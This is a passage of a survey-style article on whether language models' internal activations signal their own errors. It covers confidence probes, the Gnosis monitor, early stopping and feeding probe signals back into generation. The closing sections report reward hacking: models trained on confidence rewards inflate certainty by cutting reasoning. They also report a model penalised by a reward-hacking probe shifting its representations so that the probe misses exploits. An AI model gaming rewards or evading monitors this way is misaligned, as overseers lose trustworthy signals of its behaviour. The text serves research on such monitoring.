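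Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain information that the model doesn't use well when asked directly. However, the verbalizer may have added its own inferences, and the task didn't involve finding a mistake. The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

Even if giving a model the reader's explanation of its activations improved its answers, the information would come from an instrument, as when the person in Song and colleagues' example learns of a fever from a thermometer. One could call the model and its reader a single system that monitors itself, but the model alone would still be reading a report about itself, much as it does when it rereads its written reasoning.

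Researchers can also feed an internal state back into a model without putting it into words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this on questions that required two factual steps. The model could do each step separately but often failed to combine them. Its accuracy was 19.57% when it answered normally and 35.71% with a chain of thought. When the researchers patched a hidden state from one part of the computation into another, accuracy rose to 50%. They chose which state to move and where to put it, so the model didn't have to detect that anything had gone wrong.

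## Can an internal signal of error improve a model's reasoning?

A warning that an answer is probably wrong needs only a single number, unlike the paragraphs a verbalizer writes about each activation. Researchers usually get this number by training a probe on the activations behind answers they already know to be right or wrong. Software can use the number to stop the model, make it try again or alert it to a doubtful claim.

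Most studies use AUROC to measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A well-calibrated score also matches the actual success rate, so about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right.

### Early evidence

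*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied two kinds of confidence in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, the model proposed an answer and then saw it again with the options "True" and "False", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50%. With examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers the model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

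In the other test, the model predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an added output to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.864. The prediction also depended on other text in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

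Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a model's activations show if a sentence is true. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as ones giving the right or wrong atomic number for hydrogen. They trained a small classifier on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was right 71% of the time on average with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. When they asked OPT directly whether the sentences were true, with a few examples in the prompt, it was right only about 54% of the time. OPT's activations therefore contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

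The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. It was right 64% of the time at the best layer, and 71% after the researchers adjusted the cut-off. GPT-4, which saw only the text, was right 84% of the time. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that later researchers found the classifier had learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training sentences but not in others.

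### Gnosis

Those early classifiers read a single vector, usually at the end of a sentence. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, describe Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters that reads a frozen model's activity over the whole of its answer. Gnosis takes in both the final layer's vector at every token and all the attention maps, which are tables of how much each token drew on each earlier one.

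Gnosis first compresses these inputs to a fixed size, for example 192 vectors and a grid of 256 by 256 for each attention map. The cost of the later steps therefore doesn't grow with the length of the answer. One branch of the network looks for patterns among neighbouring vectors and then across the whole sequence, and condenses them into a summary. The other branch describes each attention map, including how widely the attention is spread and how far back it reaches. It then combines these descriptions across layers and attention heads into a second summary. A small network g turns the two summaries into a probability that the answer is right:

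p = σ(g(z_states, z_attention)),

where each z is a summary and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

To train Gnosis, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each model answer about 14,000 competition-style mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. They compared the answers with the known solutions, so nobody had to label them by hand. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

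loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For the largest model, gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two processors and cost $25.

The researchers compared Gnosis with judges that read the text of the answer, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the AUROCs for two of the models:

| Questions | Model that answered | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
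| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Competition mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Trivia | gpt-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis does well for a network that has no factual knowledge of its own. But Gemini was better at judging gpt-oss-20B's mathematics, and a stronger current judge would probably match Gnosis in some of the other comparisons. Gnosis is also much faster, taking about 25 milliseconds to judge an answer of up to 24,000 tokens, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score text took almost 2.5 seconds. Reading the whole answer improved its judgments too. On mathematics answers from Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis scored 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a probe that read only the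 last token.

Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but it was nearly as accurate when given just the first 40% of an answer. It also worked on related models. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B had an AUROC of 0.93 on Qwen3 4B Thinking's mathematics answers, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the 4B model itself. It transfers less well between models that write in different styles, such as a reasoning model and one that answers briefly, and Ghasemabadi and Niu don't expect it to work on unrelated models.

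The mathematics score combines problems from AMC12, AIME and HMMT, which differ considerably in difficulty. A monitor could get part of its score by recognising which problems are hard, without detecting errors in the solutions. This might also be why 40% of an answer is enough.

### Which errors a model notices and which it can fix

When a model picks its most probable answer, that probability gives it no reason to prefer another. To detect its own error, it needs a second assessment that can conflict with the first. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for such an assessment in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable token, and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was right, and answered a second time.

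Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The researchers trained probes on the activation at the line break right after the answer. Attention covers only the text up to that point, so this activation couldn't depend on the instruction to check the answer, which came later in the prompt.

The probe predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of signals in Gemma's output, such as its stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens, reached 0.715. Token probability alone was about as good as chance, at 0.481.

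The researchers also tested whether Gemma uses this information. When they replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a layer about halfway up, restored about 74% of that ability. Removing only the line break's activation made no difference, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. At some later positions, probes could detect the signal, but restoring the activations had no effect.

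Predicting which errors Gemma could fix was much harder. It changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the output signals did no better than chance. The probe did better on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.568 for the output signals.

The figure of 0.958 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. For most of the wrong answers that Gemma accepted, the internal signal also favoured acceptance, so in those cases it gave no warning of the error. The activations also came from Gemma reading its answer in a new prompt, not from the run that produced it. Gemma could judge answers in much the same way when the researchers had made them up. Kumaran and colleagues compare the process to recognising a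 fact that one failed to recall. It is useful for checking an answer, but it gives Gemma no record of how it reached that answer.

Better error detection would have a limited benefit here. If Gemma had revised every wrong answer and corrected a third of them, its accuracy would have risen by about 8 points instead of 3.7. The gain might be even smaller, since the errors it missed could be harder to fix.

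### Finding the faulty step

Unlike a trivia answer, a long solution has steps a model can go back to, so an error signal would be more useful if it showed where the error is. Samanta and colleagues found that repairs succeed more often once the first error is removed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can locate errors made by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems.

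They defined the failing step by what the model could still achieve from each point. After every second step or so, they had the model finish the solution several times and recorded the share of correct answers, p(t). The best rate still to come is

best(t) = max of p(t′) over all t′ ≥ t,

and the failing step is the first at which best(t) is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates after four successive steps are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0, and stay at 0. The second step looks bad, but the solution recovers, so the failing step is the fourth. Some wrong solutions have no failing step because the model could have succeeded from any point, which the researchers call near misses. In others, the model had almost no chance from the start.

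A probe trained on whether the final answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. But at a 50% cut-off, it rated 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions with a failing step, and 47% of the near misses, as probably right. A stricter cut-off would catch more of these failures but also flag more correct solutions.

The researchers trained another probe to locate the failing step. For the smaller model, it came within two steps of that step 46.3% of the time. A rule that always pointed to the same fraction of the way through the solution did so 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the one probe they tested scored 42.9% and the rule scored 50.3%.

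The activations may still contain the information despite these results. The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the probes had picked up something besides length. The labels were also noisy, since the researchers estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 attempts. They suspect this noise was the main limit on the scores. Even so, nobody could use these probes to tell a model where to resume its work.

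### Stopping, retrying and correcting

The clearest measured gain for reasoning comes from stopping early. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge each candidate answer that a reasoning model reaches while it works. They then stopped an 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe was confident enough in a candidate:

| Stopping rule on the MATH benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
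|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | none |
| Stop when the probe is 90% confident | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop when the probe is 85% confident | 88.2% | 24% |

Using the probe to decide when to stop worked better than stopping after a fixed number of candidate answers. For a similar number of tokens, a probe with a cut-off of 80% gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for the fixed number. But the method only saves tokens and doesn't solve more problems than letting the model finish. The savings are plausible, since Kang and colleagues found that later candidates usually repeat the one before.

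Software could also abandon a solution that is going badly, or pass the question to a stronger model. Ghasemabadi and Niu suggest both uses for Gnosis, but their main experiments measure only its predictions. Abstaining is simpler, and Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest that it raises accuracy, though it leaves some questions unanswered.

An internal signal of error can improve a model's answers only if it changes what the model does. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that prompting a model to reconsider when its entropy was high raised accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues propose asking a model to revise an answer only when its activations suggest that it can find a better one. This signal had an AUROC of 0.614 for Gemma, so using it would avoid some useless revisions but still prompt many others.

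Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, come closest to returning an internal signal to the model. At the interpretability company Goodfire, they attached probes to Gemma 3 12B while it wrote long factual answers. One probe located factual claims and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the software opened a separate conversation in which Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. The software then inserted Gemma's response into the original answer, where Gemma could read it as it continued writing.

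This procedure cut false claims by roughly 30% without further training of Gemma. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve Gemma's corrections, using additional probes to provide the reward. When the software also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the reduction reached 58%. The researchers attribute 13 percentage points of this reduction to fixing false claims, 10 to Gemma making fewer of them in the first place, and 35 to placing the corrections in the answer, which made Gemma's later claims more accurate.

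Here an internal signal improved the output without hurting performance on standard benchmarks. Some of the benefit may come from giving the model a chance to reconsider rather than from the signal's accuracy. Errors in this task are also easier to fix than errors in a proof or a calculation. A model can retract a doubtful date and leave the rest of its answer alone, but if it doubts one digit of a multiplication, it has to redo everything that depends on that digit.

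### Unfamiliar tasks

A probe is often less accurate on tasks outside its training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict its own success, and its predictions had an AUROC of 0.606 on story completion and 0.687 on writing Python functions. It gave nearly every story a low chance of success. Adding both tasks to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853 and 0.881.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in reasoning models. A probe trained on GSM8K's school problems worked almost as well on MATH. On harder AIME problems, the average gap between its confidence and the actual success rate was 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME. The GSM8K probe's AUROC on logic puzzles was only 0.56. A cut-off that safely saves tokens on one benchmark could therefore make a model stop too soon on another.

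Some error signals carry over to new tasks better than others. Kumaran and colleagues found that the signal for noticing an error in trivia also worked when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but the signal for whether Gemma could fix the error did not. Gnosis kept some of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which it hadn't been trained on, but scored lower there than on mathematics or trivia.

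### Hard questions and wrong answers

Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a measure of difficulty can be mistaken for a measure of error. Subhnil and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. It reached an AUROC of 0.77–0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe on the activations. When they removed the influence of difficulty, length and three other properties from the probe's scores, its AUROC fell to 0.72–0.73. The scores still contained some information about the particular solution, but less than the original AUROC suggests.

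Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. If confidence reflected only a question's general difficulty, each model should have been no more confident on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. Model A's estimated chance of success was 46.3% on its own questions and 40.8% on B's, while model B's was 47.7% on its own and 40.9% on A's. Each model's confidence therefore partly reflected its own knowledge, but the effect was small.

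The evidence from Gemma is more encouraging. Kumaran and colleagues trained a separate probe to estimate whether Gemma could answer each question correctly. That probe's direction in the activations was almost unrelated to the one that predicted whether Gemma would reject its answer (cosine similarity 0.007). Gemma's assessment of an answer therefore reflected more than the question's difficulty.

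Software can use an internal error signal to decide when a model should retry a problem. If the signal mainly detects difficulty rather than error, it will send the model back to problems it can't solve, where another attempt is least likely to help. It may also miss mistakes on easy problems that the model could have fixed immediately.

### When training rewards the signal

If confidence goes along with correctness, a developer might reward a model for being confident and do without answer keys. In one common version, the reward for a solution of T tokens is

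reward = −(1/T) × Σ H(t),

where H(t) is the entropy of the model's prediction at token t. But a model can raise this reward by becoming more certain, whether or not it becomes more accurate. A model that always answered "prime" with complete certainty would earn the maximum, even when asked about 91.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that rewarding models for their own confidence improved results on several mathematics and science benchmarks, with models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the method can work if the model already has a reasonable chance of producing good solutions and its confidence tracks correctness on the task.

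Longer training can destroy the connection between a model's certainty and its correctness. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with four different rewards for certainty. With the entropy reward, accuracy on a coding benchmark peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps. With another certainty reward, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200. Ordinary training, which rewarded the model when its programs passed tests, reached 15.4% at step 100 and was still improving.

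The model had learned to give short answers, which bring higher certainty. Under all four rewards, its average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and it left out much of the reasoning it needed. Its measured confidence kept rising, so anyone who watched only that number would have thought training was going well. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) also found that maximising certainty directly raised accuracy at first and then ruined the model. Using certainty only to compare solutions was more stable in that study, but Jin and colleagues' model collapsed even with the same measure of certainty.

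A model's confidence can stop indicating whether it is right, even when training doesn't reward confidence. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model rewarded only for correct final answers. During training, the model became more certain at the most important tokens of all its solutions, and by the end it was more certain in wrong solutions than in right ones. A confidence cut-off chosen before such training could therefore be badly wrong afterwards.

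Training a model against a probe can change the activations the probe reads, much as penalising written reasoning can change the text. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers penalised a model whenever a probe at layer 22 detected that it was exploiting a flaw in its task. The model's representations shifted at that layer and a nearby one, so the probe missed some exploits it would have detected before.

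Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the source of the reward fixed. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's corrections. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also used a critic that scores answers from attention signals and kept it unchanged throughout training. With a frozen copy, a model can still learn to write text that makes the probe give a wrong score, but it can't get the reward just by changing its own activations.
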